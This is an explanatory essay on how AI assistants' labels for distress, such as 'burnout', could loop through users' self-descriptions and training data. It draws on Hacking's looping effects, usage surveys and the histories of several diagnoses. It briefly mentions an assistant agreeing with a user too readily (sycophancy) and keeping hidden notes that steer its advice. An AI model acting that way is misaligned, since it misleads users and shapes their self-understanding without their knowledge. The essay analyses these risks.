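# Feedback loops between AI models of users and how users come to describe themselves

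## The loop and its parts

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from human writing, which is full of words for being unwell. When a person describes a bad month, the assistant can answer with one of those words. The person may start to use it, and their later writing may end up in the text a developer uses to train the next assistant. This is a feedback loop because each side's output becomes the other side's input. The loop carries distress categories, which are the labels people use to sort mental suffering, from formal diagnoses such as depression to popular terms such as burnout. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for an older kind of loop that doesn't involve AI, in which a classification changes the people it classifies and their change alters the classification.

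### One user, five links

An invented user, Nora, tells a general-purpose assistant that she is tired all the time and dreads going to work. She uses no clinical terms. The assistant says this sounds like burnout and lists a few common signs, three of which she recognises. She later tells a friend that she is burnt out, and over the next few weeks she starts new chats by writing that she has burnout and asking how to raise it with her boss. Her provider trains on users' chats, and some of hers become a small part of the training data for a successor model, which therefore learns from a user who is tired, dreads work and says she has burnout.

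The word could as easily have been "anxiety" as "burnout", and Nora's message would also fit a thyroid problem or a bad manager. The choice affects which remedies she would look for, because "burnout" implies that the trouble is in her job and "anxiety" implies that it is in her.

Developers build an assistant like this in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and so learns that people who write about exhaustion and dread of work often write "burnout" nearby. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and ratings of the model's answers to shape how the assistant behaves, including whether it offers a label and how firmly. Nora's conversations with the finished assistant can change a model's parameters only through a later round of training.

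The loop therefore needs five links, and each could fail.

1. Categories enter the model. Human writing supplies the word burnout and the kind of complaint that goes with it. This link would break if the assistant drew its vocabulary for distress from a fixed list that users' writing never touched.
2. The model interprets the user. From two sentences the assistant forms a user model, which is the information it holds about the person it is talking to, in its internal activations or in stored text. Here the break comes if the assistant simply helps with the tiredness and the dread, in Nora's own terms. *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint on systems that act on inferences about people's mental lives, proposes a test: hold her message fixed, change or withhold the interpretation, and see whether the reply differs. If it does not, the interpretation did no work.
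3. The user takes up the description. Uptake fails if Nora shrugs the word off. It also fails, less obviously, if she had been calling it burnout for a year already, because then the assistant only handed her own word back to her.
4. The user's words return to training. They do not return if she has opted out, if the provider leaves chats alone, or if she only ever uses the word aloud. A public post about her burnout is another route, and no chat setting closes it.
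5. The developer trains the next model. Filtering may remove her text, or other text may swamp it, so that the successor answers the next tired person exactly as its predecessor would have.

Researchers have studied each of these links, mostly in separate fields and on separate groups of people. The complete loop is a hypothesis. Separate evidence for each of the five links is not evidence for the whole loop, because an effect can shrink at every step. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a thousand people write messages like Nora's, that the assistant suggests the word "burnout" to 400 of them, that 100 of those adopt it when they otherwise would not have, and that 20 of those write it somewhere a developer collects. The successor model then trains on 20 extra cases of burnout, in a corpus that already contains an enormous number. *Mental AI* similarly concludes that no single component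 establishes the whole of a closely related loop, in which a system's guess about a person alters the later evidence about that person.

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give the general mathematical form. They treat the user and the AI system as two dynamical systems, each with an internal state $x$, an input $u$ and an output $y$. At every step a system updates its state and emits an output:

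$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

The term $w$ stands for outside disturbances. The two systems are coupled because the AI's output is the user's input, and the outputs of all the users together form the AI's next input. In Nora's case, $x$ covers how she feels and how she understands it, $u$ is the reply containing the word "burnout", and $y$ is what she types afterwards. Dean and colleagues add the condition that the user's $f$ must respond to the AI's output. If Nora would have described herself the same way whatever the assistant replied, the two have exchanged text without forming a loop. They also point out that the usual practice of training on a large static dataset leaves out this coupling. A developer who trains that way treats users' descriptions of themselves as facts about users, without considering that the AI may have shaped those descriptions.

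Much of their discussion concerns recommender systems, where a video platform can revise its estimate of a viewer based on the last video watched. With a chat assistant, the feedback loop runs at two speeds. Within a conversation, or between conversations if the product keeps notes, the word Nora adopted affects the next reply almost at once. Through training, it affects replies only when the developer builds a successor, and by then it is mixed with everyone else's words.

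Because the data pool many users' descriptions, Nora's alone leaves no trace. The slow route matters only if many users' descriptions shift in the same direction. That is conceivable, since a single assistant talks with very many people and may offer similar words to everyone who writes a similar message. Friends and doctors differ more from one another, so some of their influence would cancel out. If the shifts did line up, the range of descriptions in the data might narrow. This would resemble model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

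### What changes when a description changes

Saying that the assistant "changed Nora's mental state" would conflate things that can change independently. *Mental AI* separates four of them: the state itself; the person's interpretation and report of it; outward expression, including behaviour and bodily signs as well as language; and how other people and institutions treat the person.

On the Sunday Nora first messages the assistant, she is sleeping five hours a night and would rate her dread of Monday at seven out of ten. Six weeks later, both numbers are the same. If a friend had asked how she was that first Sunday, before she wrote to the assistant, she would have said that she was tired and did not want to go in. Now she says that she is burnt out. Because her description has changed while her state has not, anyone who has only her writing to go on, as a developer does, would wrongly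 conclude that she had become burnt out since her first message.

Nora's feelings can also change while her self-description stays the same. If she takes two weeks' leave and sleeps properly, her dread may drop to a three, but she may go on describing herself as someone with burnout because that is how she has come to explain her year. Her expression may change separately, for example if she stops eating lunch with her colleagues or writes longer messages to the assistant. Her treatment by others can change even if she has since decided that "burnout" was the wrong word. The friend she told on Tuesday may stop inviting her out in order to spare her, and her manager may take her off the front desk.

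The preprint sets this out in equations, of which the one for the report is the most useful here. In shortened form it reads

$$r_{t+1} = g_r(m_{t+1}, a_t, \dots)$$

where $r$ is the report, $m$ the underlying state and $a$ the system's response to the user. Because $a$ appears alongside $m$, the report can move while the state stays where it was. The system's private inference does not appear in the equation at all, and *Mental AI* leaves it out deliberately. Whatever the assistant's activations encode about Nora cannot touch her description of herself until it surfaces in a reply, or in something that another person does. The equations mark routes an effect could take; whether any effect takes them is a matter for experiment.

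Suppose the assistant guesses in March that Nora is burned out, and in May she reports burnout. The guess may have been right from the start. Her state may have changed since then, for instance because she began avoiding work and found it harder to go back. Or only the way she describes her state may have changed. Her text looks the same in all three cases. Acting on the guess may have helped produce the evidence that now seems to confirm it, a problem the preprint calls criterion endogeneity.

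### How many people have such conversations

The slow route needs large numbers of people, so it matters how many bring their distress to a general assistant. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, and they estimated 27% themselves. That figure combines emotional support, companionship, wellbeing guidance and therapy-like conversation, and they name inconsistent terminology as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

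The firmest figure for American adults comes from *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). One in five chatbot users said they had used chatbots "for emotional support or advice". About half of adults use chatbots, so this is one adult in ten. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports twice that share among adults under 30.

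Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates of use. According to WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*, a poll by the health policy organisation KFF found that 16% of US adults had used AI tools for their mental health in the past year. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in which a quarter used AI for physical or mental health information. That question would include people who only looked up a physical problem, such as a sprained ankle.

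*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had gone to chatbots for emotional support or advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a higher figure of 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people by the researchers' estimate. Its sample runs up to age 21, and the older respondents were the heavier users. An earlier survey by the same team, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), found 13.1%. Most of that rise is probably real, but the earlier question covered feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", while RAND's account of the later one adds "stressed". If the question did change, the added word may have brought in some people who felt stressed but would not have said yes to the original wording.

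One English survey is an outlier. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found that only 2.7% of students had used AI platforms for mental health support in the past year. They offer a good explanation. Most surveys ask people what they use AI for and include emotional support among the options, whereas theirs asked where students had gone for mental health support and listed AI beside websites, school staff and specialist services. A fifteen-year-old who complains to ChatGPT about a friend may not consider that mental health support. The survey also predates most of the others, and the schools were not a random sample. At the other extreme, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a peak of 64% among people aged 25 to 34, from a poll the charity commissioned.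 Age and date cannot plausibly explain the whole gap between these two British figures.

| Survey | Sample | What the question covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% of adults, 20% of chatbot users |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Having used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
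| *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* | 1,055 people in the US aged 12–21, February–March 2025 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| RAND | 1,009 people in the US aged 12–21, November 2025 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 students in England, mostly aged 11–18, February–May 2025 | AI as one of many sources of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

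People in distress are over-represented among these users. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among those with severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. In the English data, each standard deviation increase on a scale of depression and anxiety symptoms was associated with 46% higher odds of use. Neither result shows whether the distress or the AI use came first. Still, the people who bring the most distress to these conversations may also be the ones who most need a word for it.

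Many users keep these conversations private. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young users had told nobody about them. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people who already used chatbots in this way, found that 64% of those in psychological treatment had not told their therapist. When a chatbot gives one of these users a label, nobody else can question it, at least not straight away. However, 92% of the English students who used AI had also had support from somewhere else, so the assistant was seldom their only possible source of words for describing themselves.

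Some users also come with firm ideas about what an assistant is good for. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used language models for support. Participants used the models for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts, loneliness and help seeing a situation differently, but thought them inadequate for trauma or a crisis. They based these limits largely on their own experience of therapy. Such people already have words for their troubles, so an assistant's suggestion may influence them less than it influences Nora, who had none.

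All these figures count people who sought support. They do not record whether the assistant named a condition, and they can miss people who had a condition named for them. If Nora had asked for help with an email to her boss and mentioned the tiredness only in passing, she might have learned the same word from the assistant and still truthfully told Pew that she never uses chatbots for emotional support.

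## How classifying people can change them

The word "burnout" puts Nora in a category with everyone else who describes themselves that way. Hacking spent more than twenty years studying how such categories affect the people in them, and a feedback loop through an AI assistant would have to follow much the same pattern. He was writing about psychiatrists, schools and statisticians, so only part of his account applies to assistants.

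Hacking (2007) argues in *Kinds of People* that investigating a kind of person changes the people investigated, so that they are "not quite the same kind of people as before", even though researchers treat the kind as a fixed target with definite properties. The looping effect has two arcs. In the outward arc, which sociologists had already studied as labelling theory, the classification changes the people. In the return arc, experts revise the classification because those people no longer fit it. If a diagnosis upsets everyone who receives it but stays the same in the manual, only the outward arc has happened, so there is no looping effect.

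### What a new label makes possible

Hacking called the creation of new kinds of people "making up people". One of his examples is the high-functioning autist, typically an adult who was an autistic child and now has full or almost full command of language. He thought it absolutely false that there were no such people in 1950 and many in 2000. He found it plausible that in 1950 this "was not a way to be a person". Nobody then understood themselves as a high-functioning autist, or dealt with friends and employers as one, and by 2000 people did. By "making up people" he always meant this second claim, which is compatible with autism having a biological cause, something he thought almost certain.

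The diagnosis of infantile autism dates from 1943. As they grew up, some of the children who received it acquired language and social skills, and so no longer matched doctors' original idea of autism. Because of them, a new idea of an autistic person who functions well took hold. Adults who had never been diagnosed could then recognise themselves in it, and the group grew quickly and became more varied. Hacking doesn't attribute all the growth in autism figures to this loop. Schools and health services had also learned to look for the symptoms, and the criteria had widened from a narrow core to a spectrum.

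The philosophy of action partly explains how a word can do this. Tsou (2025) notes in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* that Hacking drew on Elizabeth Anscombe's theory that an intentional action is always an action under some description. Someone with no concept of burnout can take a week off because she is tired, but she can't take it off to recover from burnout, or turn down a promotion because she is prone to it. A new description therefore adds to the things a person can intend to do. The description also needs the right social setting. Hacking's essay "Making Up People" (1986) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of the French café waiter, which Fellows (2023) also discusses in *Making Up a Mimic*. A waiter in Alberta who copied the Frenchman's manner still wouldn't be that kind of waiter, because the role exists only in a certain time and place.

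Hacking also held in "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995) that new classifications change even how people remember their own pasts, as Tekin points out in *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects*. Suppose Nora quarrelled with a colleague last spring and saw it then as just a quarrel. Once she has the word "burnout", she may remember it as an early symptom, and if a doctor asks how long this has been going on, she will say since spring. Her history now supports the label, although only her description of it has changed.

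### Five elements

By 2007 Hacking thought philosophers, himself included, had paid too much attention to names and the people named. He set out five elements that interact in every case.

- **Classification:** the category itself, such as high-functioning autism.
- **People:** the individuals who fall under it, or might.
- **Institutions:** organised bodies such as clinics, schools and patient societies. Television talk shows count too, but mere customs do not.
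- **Knowledge:** whatever people take to be the facts at the time, including what later turns out to be badly wrong. Some of it belongs to experts and some is popular belief, and the two shade into each other.
- **Experts:** the professionals who produce or legitimate the knowledge, judge whether it is valid and use it in practice.

This framework, which Hacking calls "truly banal", is only a reminder that a name does little by itself. Many school systems, for instance, use criteria to decide which children get special help. The criteria are meant to detect autism, but they also come to define what counts as autism for the school, which Hacking describes as a continuing feedback effect.

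People sometimes take control of the category they have been placed in. Doctors controlled the classification "homosexual" until gay pride and the movements before it took it over. Outsiders can change a category too. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, imagines campaigners who get child prostitution recognised as a form of child abuse. The category of child abuse would then include new people, and beliefs about it would change, although neither the abusers nor the children had done anything to change it.

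### The argument about moving targets

Hacking's best-known conclusion is that kinds of people are moving targets, and for some years he took this to separate them from natural kinds. A natural kind is a category that nature supplies whatever anyone thinks of it, with gold as the standard example. Its members share properties that support prediction, so that what chemists learn from one piece of gold holds for the next. Tsou reconstructs the argument in four steps:

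1. People are aware of how others classify them and change in response.
2. So the classifications of the human sciences change the experience and behaviour of the people they cover.
3. Experts must revise the classifications to keep up with those changes.
4. So the things that the human sciences classify are inherently unstable.

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking wrote that the natural sciences have stationary targets, unlike the sciences that classify people. If he is right, few generalisations about kinds of people can last, because the people will have changed by the time anyone relies on the generalisations.

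Tekin objects to the move from step 1 to step 2 because Hacking never explains what about a person makes her respond to a label, or why she responds in one way and not another. Tekin's example is Karl, a 26-year-old doctoral student in music who begins to hear voices and is diagnosed with schizophrenia. Afterwards he spends less time in public, gives up teaching piano, sleeps too much and wonders whether to leave graduate school. His doubts about graduate school come partly from what he has read about people with his diagnosis. But he avoids public places because people look at him when he talks to himself, which is an effect of the illness, and he oversleeps because of his medication. It would therefore be a serious mistake to attribute the whole difference between Karl before and after the diagnosis to the label. Tekin wants the account to centre on a theory of the self, since the same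 self has the disorder, hears the diagnosis and undergoes the treatment.

Hacking could fairly answer that he offered a framework and left the mechanism to others. He writes that how making up people takes place "is a question for psychology and sociology." With this answer he would protect the framework but concede Tekin's point about evidence. Nora's new description of herself is as hard to trace to a single cause as the changes in Karl.

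Tsou accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows. An HIV diagnosis changes people's lives, and many feel stressed or stigmatised, but doctors don't have to revise what "HIV" means or how they test for it as a result. He calls the effect on people "classificatory feedback" and reserves "looping effects" for cases where the classification has to change as well. That requires a significant number of the people in a category to change in the same way. The slow route through training data depends on a very similar condition.

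Tsou explains the stability of some categories with Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds. In that theory, a kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some make the others more likely or an underlying mechanism maintains them. Tsou also requires some of the properties to be intrinsic to the members, as a virus or a gene variant is. Where a category tracks such a cluster, predictions hold regardless of what patients think of their label. For example, antiretroviral drugs work on people who take them but reject their HIV diagnosis. Tsou includes schizophrenia and bipolar disorder in this group, though he admits that the biological evidence is more controversial for schizophrenia than for conditions such as Down syndrome.

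Depression falls somewhere in between. A World Health Organization study found a common core of signs across cultures, including sadness, joylessness, anxiety, lack of energy and feelings of worthlessness. But depressed people in China more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, while those in Western societies more typically complain of guilt. Tsou accepts that looping may have helped create such local subtypes, and he expects more looping where social influences such as imitation largely determine the signs of a condition. By that standard, burnout looks susceptible to looping, since nobody defines it by a virus or a gene.

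Hacking has a good reply to the stable cases, because claim B doesn't require the biology to change. In 1999 he had already separated two parts of the meaning of a word like "autism". The underlying pathology, if there is one, isn't affected by what anyone calls it. The stereotype, meaning the typical examples, theories and attitudes that go with the word, does interact with people. The stereotype matters more for a loop through an assistant, since people draw on it when they describe themselves. Even if the biology of depression were entirely fixed, the way people write about being depressed could still change over time.

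The remaining disagreement is about how often looping happens. Tsou reads step 3 as a claim about all human classifications, though he acknowledges that a more charitable reader could take it as a claim about some. Hacking wrote in 1999 that the social sciences use "mostly" interactive kinds, his term then for categories that interact with their members. Even "mostly" needs more support than a set of striking cases can give, and Tsou is right that each category needs its own investigation.

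### Do only people loop?

In *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, Cooper (2004) accepts that classifying people produces feedback but argues, against Hacking, that human kinds can still be natural kinds. In a passage that Tsou quotes, she grants that only human kinds are affected by their members' ideas, but points out that only bacteria are affected by antibiotics. She argues that Hacking would also need to show that the influence of ideas is metaphysically deeper than the influence of drugs, and she finds no argument for this.

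Khalidi thinks that things other than people can go through the whole loop. The usual example in this literature is cannabis. After governments classed it as an illegal drug, people grew it in hidden operations and produced much stronger strains. Tsou describes how these changes in turn affected the way the plants are classified. They now differ so much that some botanists recognise three species, though most still recognise one.

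"Making Up People" is an early argument that describing people can be enough to change them, whereas a description affects other things only through what people do to them. Hacking wrote that tuberculosis bacilli die if somebody uses a vaccine against them, but "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". Similarly, classifying cannabis as illegal did not affect the plant until growers changed how they grew it.

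Hacking's later examples weaken that answer. He accepted that refugee women who speak no English may acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because others classify them so, and that the label "autistic" affects children with severe communication problems partly through the people around them. Critics argued that if a label can affect a child through her parents, it can presumably affect a plant through its grower. Hacking's defenders can still say that the child responds to what her parents' behaviour means to her, while the plant responds to light and water. Allen, in *Kinds behaving badly*, defends him in part along similar lines, arguing that humans can generate feedback in a wider variety of ways. These replies show a real difference between people and plants, but probably a smaller one than Hacking claimed in 1999.

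By 2007 Hacking had given up "interactive kinds" as a distinct class, along with natural kinds. He replied to Cooper that neither class is clear enough for anyone to say whether the two are distinct. He still held that classifications and the people classified affect each other. "Interactive kind" is still a handy name for a category whose members can react to being in it, so long as it isn't taken to mark a sharp boundary in nature. Very little in the AI loop depends on how this dispute is settled. Whether or not depression is a natural kind, people can adopt the word, and a developer can train a model on what they write.

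### Three routes from a label to a person

The refugee and autism examples also show that "the label changed her" can describe quite different events, which discussions of looping often fail to distinguish.

In the simplest case, a person knows the label and responds to it. Hacking wrote in 1995, "Thinking of me as an H changes how I think of me." Khalidi distinguishes self-fulfilling classifications, which people grow into, from self-defeating ones, which they change their behavior to escape. Karl responds in both ways. He reads that people with schizophrenia can't keep jobs and begins to doubt himself, and he reads that some have poor hygiene and washes so much that he annoys his roommates.

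A label can also affect a person through how others treat them, even if their own opinion of it hardly matters. If a manager hears that Nora is burnt out and gives her best project to someone else, Nora may come to feel less capable because her work is now less demanding. How she later describes herself would then reflect a change in her circumstances that the label caused.

Finally, people can be classified without knowing it. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, an essay on AI and looping effects, calls this "covert" classification. Its author found in his Twitter settings that the platform had tagged him as interested in AI research, Arsenal and capybaras, and had already been using those tags to choose posts for him. The essay also counts as covert the way people treat someone according to an unspoken opinion of them. That case is better treated separately, because Nora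 could notice how people behave towards her and ask about it. With an AI assistant, she might have nothing to notice. It might store a note that she has burnout, then answer her questions about a difficult colleague by suggesting rest. She would see only ordinary advice, and in time she might attribute the trouble with her colleague to her own exhaustion without ever having read the note.

One label can affect a person by all three routes at once, but each route leaves different evidence. An interviewer can ask Nora whether she thinks of herself as burnt out. To learn how her manager's opinion affected her, a researcher would need to know what the manager did. Nora can't answer questions about a note she doesn't know exists, so the researcher would have to vary the note and see whether her later descriptions of herself differed.

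### When the classifier is an assistant

An assistant most obviously replaces the expert among Hacking's five elements, but it does only part of the expert's job. It uses knowledge about burnout when it lists the signs and suggests that Nora has them. In an ordinary conversation it doesn't produce that knowledge, and it has no recognised authority to say which categories are valid. Lorna Wing, the British child psychiatrist who brought the name "Asperger's" into English in 1981, could change what her colleagues meant by autism because they accepted her as an authority. If "burnout" fits thousands of an assistant's users badly, there may be no one in Wing's position to notice. The users' complaints may enter a training corpus, but the developer's engineers are trying to build a better assistant and have no particular interest in burnout. The return arc can therefore run without anyone deciding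 to revise the category. The successor model would associate the word with a slightly different set of complaints.

Hacking credited talk shows with spreading expert ideas among the public, and assistants have taken over some of that role. A model trained on textbooks and forum posts can combine the two in a single answer, and its user may not be able to tell which part came from where. The answer usually includes a small theory as well as a label. Nora learns a word and also the idea that her tiredness comes from her job. *The looping effects of psychological theories* (2025), an article in the journal *Theory & Psychology*, extends Hacking's concept from classifications to theories of this kind. The extension suits assistants well, because someone could absorb the idea that unexpressed anger causes exhaustion, start looking for anger in herself and report finding it without ever receiving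 a diagnosis.

Most of the institutions in Hacking's account are missing when an assistant suggests a label. A doctor's diagnosis can lead to sick leave or special help at school, but an assistant's suggestion leads to neither until somebody with authority accepts it. For that reason alone, an assistant's labels may influence people less than a clinic's. But institutions also bring people together to dispute a label, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't put Nora in touch with others who have been given the same one. The assistant's developer is an institution in Hacking's sense, because it is an organised body that can set rules for when the assistant names a condition, but unlike a psychiatric association, it has no duty to maintain the category.

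An AI assistant leaves the classification and the people classified much as they were. It gets the word "burnout" from human writing, and Nora is as able to accept or refuse the word as any patient. But the assistant can also store a description of one individual. A diagnosis is a public category that covers many people, who can compare experiences. An assistant's notes can describe Nora alone, and they can change with her reactions while the meaning of "burnout" stays the same for everyone else. The notes will also leave out most of who she is, and if she learns to talk to the assistant in the terms it handles well, she will mention the missing parts less and less. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, the loop will widen once assistants act on a user's behalf. For example, an agent that declined invitations because its notes described Nora as burnt out would change her life as well as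 the words she uses to describe herself.

Philosophers disagree about whether the assistant takes part in the loop or only passes labels along. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, a dissertation on new categories such as "virtual therapist" and "AI companion", argues that language models are direct participants, both classified and classifier, because they can talk about their own use of language, respond to situation and culture, and help to create knowledge. She relies on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and makes no claim about consciousness. Her conclusion that a model is a classifier applies directly to Nora. Her conclusion that it is also classified has little bearing on burnout, because the categories she has in mind mostly describe AI systems and people's relationships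 with them.

Fellows takes nearly the opposite view. She calls AI tools "mimics" because they seem able to react to a label as a person would, but cannot. She argues that when people let mimics do the classifying, looping slows down and labels become harder to resist or reinterpret, because mimics don't change in response. That was a fair warning in 2023, but it is too strong as a description of a conversation with a current assistant. If Nora objects that she isn't burnt out, only badly managed, the assistant will probably stop using the word, and it may agree with her too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. But her objection doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next tired user who writes the same two sentences is as likely to hear about burnout as she was.

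## What the history of diagnoses shows

Chatbots have been widely used only since late 2022, so there are no long-term records of the labels people learn from them. Doctors have much longer records of diagnoses, and in several cases patients' symptoms changed while a diagnosis was spreading. These cases give a rough idea of how quickly a label can change what people say about themselves, but it is hard to prove that the label caused the change. When diagnoses rise, more people may be ill, doctors may be looking harder for the illness, or people may be describing old troubles in new words.

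### Multiple personality and fugue

In *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), Hacking traced the history of multiple personality, now called dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have two or more separate selves. In 1972 psychiatrists still regarded it as a curiosity, with perhaps a hundred cases on record since the 1790s. By 1986 an estimated 6,000 patients had received the diagnosis.

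The symptoms changed too. Fellows recounts from the book that an early patient known as Eve had three personalities, and after a film about her, most new patients also had three. A later patient, Sybil, had sixteen. A book about her appeared in 1973 and a film three years later, and the average number of personalities rose from three to sixteen. Childhood trauma, the usual explanation for the disorder, doesn't account for this increase, so imitation of the famous cases is the best explanation.

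A feedback loop is a less certain explanation for the rise in patients diagnosed with multiple personality disorder. Therapists who believed in the diagnosis argued that earlier doctors had missed these patients or misdiagnosed them with schizophrenia, and that careful questioning brings out selves a patient has hidden. But asking a patient about other selves may also suggest the idea, and the case notes look the same whether the therapist uncovered a self or suggested one.

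Hacking's *Mad Travelers* (1998) describes a short-lived epidemic of what doctors called fugue. In 1887 a Bordeaux doctor, Philippe Tissié, described Albert Dadas, a gas fitter who kept leaving home in a trance-like state and once got as far as Moscow. Other French doctors soon reported patients with the same condition, as did some in Italy and Germany. By about 1909 the diagnosis had largely disappeared. Medical papers and lectures spread the label, but Hacking thought it also depended on social conditions, including conscription. In France, a conscript who wandered off could avoid punishment for desertion if he was diagnosed with fugue. Britain and the United States had no conscription at the time and hardly any fugue. The same facts also support a rival explanation, that men had always run off and French doctors had a reason to diagnose some of them as ill for about twenty years.

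### Anorexia in Hong Kong

Around 1990 the Hong Kong psychiatrist Sing Lee described patients who starved themselves without the fear of getting fat that Western doctors considered the core of anorexia. According to the review *The rise of eating disorders in Asia*, these patients typically said they felt bloated, had stomach pains or were not hungry. Over the following years, reports of such patients steadily declined, while bulimia and anorexia with a fear of fatness increased. Lee's clinic saw 195 patients with anorexia or bulimia between 1987 and 2007, about twice as many in the second half of that period as in the first.

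Ethan Watters popularised the story in *Crazy Like Us* (2010). In November 1994 a schoolgirl with anorexia collapsed and died on a Hong Kong street. Reporters used Western accounts of the illness to explain her death, and Watters says other young women then took on the Western form. His account puts too much weight on one death. The review describes a gradual change, and bulimia, a different disorder, also increased. Over the same years, it became more common for people in Hong Kong to want to be thin and to be dissatisfied with their bodies. A young woman who had come to fear fatness would tell a doctor so whether or not she had read about anorexia.

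The fear of fatness was not always part of the Western form either. William Gull in London and Charles Lasègue in Paris published the classic descriptions of anorexia in the 1870s, and neither mentioned it. *Contemporary reflections on William Gull's case studies of anorexia nervosa* argues that two such experienced doctors are unlikely to have both missed it. *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* notes that clinicians have more recently reported anorexia without this fear in Singapore, Malaysia, Ghana, India, Sri Lanka and Japan, and among Asian patients living in Western countries.

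People evidently starve themselves with or without a fear of fatness, and the reasons they give vary with time and place. The clinic records can't show whether Lee's later patients had a different reason for not eating or had learned to give their doctors a different one.

### Tic-like behaviours and online videos

The quickest change took months. Young people began arriving at clinics with sudden jerks and shouted words that resembled Tourette syndrome. Doctors classed these symptoms as functional, meaning that patients weren't faking them but no known disease of the nervous system explained them. Müller‐Vahl and Edwards (2021), in *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic‐like Behaviors*, date the first cases to spring 2019 and describe two proposed causes, the COVID-19 pandemic and popular YouTube and TikTok influencers who displayed tic-like behaviour.

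In Germany the link to videos is unusually clear. A young man with Tourette syndrome launched a YouTube channel in February 2019, and patients at Müller-Vahl's clinic in Hannover later said his phrases. Stress can make people ill, but it doesn't explain why strangers in different towns said the same odd phrase.

The pandemic can't have caused the cases of 2019, though it may explain many of the later ones. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* reports that American specialists diagnosed 60% more new patients with functional movement disorders in the first eight months of the pandemic. Only 4 of 45 such patients had tic-like behaviours, so the videos can account for little of that increase. At a French clinic, the share of patients admitted for movement disorders who had functional disorders rose from the usual 4% to 9%. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022) reviews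 the evidence on both causes. The two are compatible, since pandemic strain may have made more young people susceptible while the videos influenced which symptoms some of them developed.

In this case people's behaviour changed, not just the words they used for it. But the videos gave them movements and sounds to copy, which an assistant's written reply does not.

### Why autism and ADHD diagnoses have risen

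Diagnoses of autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have risen for decades. Wider criteria, fuller recording, easier access to assessment, greater awareness and a real increase in symptoms could all have contributed. A looping effect would require people to know the label, so it would fall mainly under greater awareness.

Danish records allow an estimate of how much changes in criteria and recording contributed to the rise in autism diagnoses. Denmark changed its criteria for autism in 1994, and in 1995 its health register began to count diagnoses made outside hospital admissions, as Live Science's *Autism's Rise* explains. In *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Hansen, Schendel and Parner studied everyone born in the country from 1980 through 1991. That was 677,915 people, according to Science News' *Increase in Denmark’s autism diagnoses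 caused by reporting changes*, and autism diagnoses among them rose fivefold. The new criteria and the new way of counting accounted for 60% of the increase. The researchers could not explain the other 40%, and in Aarhus University's *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism* Parner called for more work on it. Access, awareness and a real change in children could all have contributed.

*Autism phenotype versus registered diagnosis in Swedish children* (Lundström, Reichenberg and colleagues, 2015) examines whether autism symptoms became more common along with diagnoses. The researchers compared two sets of children born over the same ten years. They had symptom measurements for 19,993 twins, diagnosed or not, and national register diagnoses for all of the roughly 1.08 million children born in Sweden in those years. The share of children with autism symptoms stayed stable while registered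 diagnoses rose substantially. In Akademiliv (2015), a University of Gothenburg news site, the researchers said the likely reasons for the rise were wider criteria, more people seeking help, and professionals knowing more about autism.

The mix of children receiving the diagnosis also changed. *Epidemiology of Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports that in Stockholm County between 2001 and 2011, autism with intellectual disability rose only from 2.8 to 3.4 per thousand children, while autism without intellectual disability rose from 1.4 to 11. Doctors and parents have more room for judgement when a child has no intellectual disability, so a change in what people think autism looks like could have a large effect.

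ADHD follows a similar pattern. The review *Overdiagnosis of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder in Children and Adolescents* found rising diagnoses in 27 of the 30 studies that estimated the trend in prevalence. Six studies of the behaviours themselves found them stable or declining over several decades.

A Swedish study may explain how ADHD diagnoses can rise when symptoms do not. *Changes in parental attitudes toward attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder impairment over time* analysed questionnaires from the parents of 27,240 nine-year-old twins. At the same clinically relevant level of symptoms, parents of children born in 2007–2009 reported 27% more impairment than parents of children born in 1995–1997. A diagnosis of ADHD requires impairment as well as symptoms, so an equally restless child would have been more likely to qualify in the later group. Parents may have learned to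 see restlessness as more disabling. Or school may have become harder for restless children, in which case the parents were reporting a real change.

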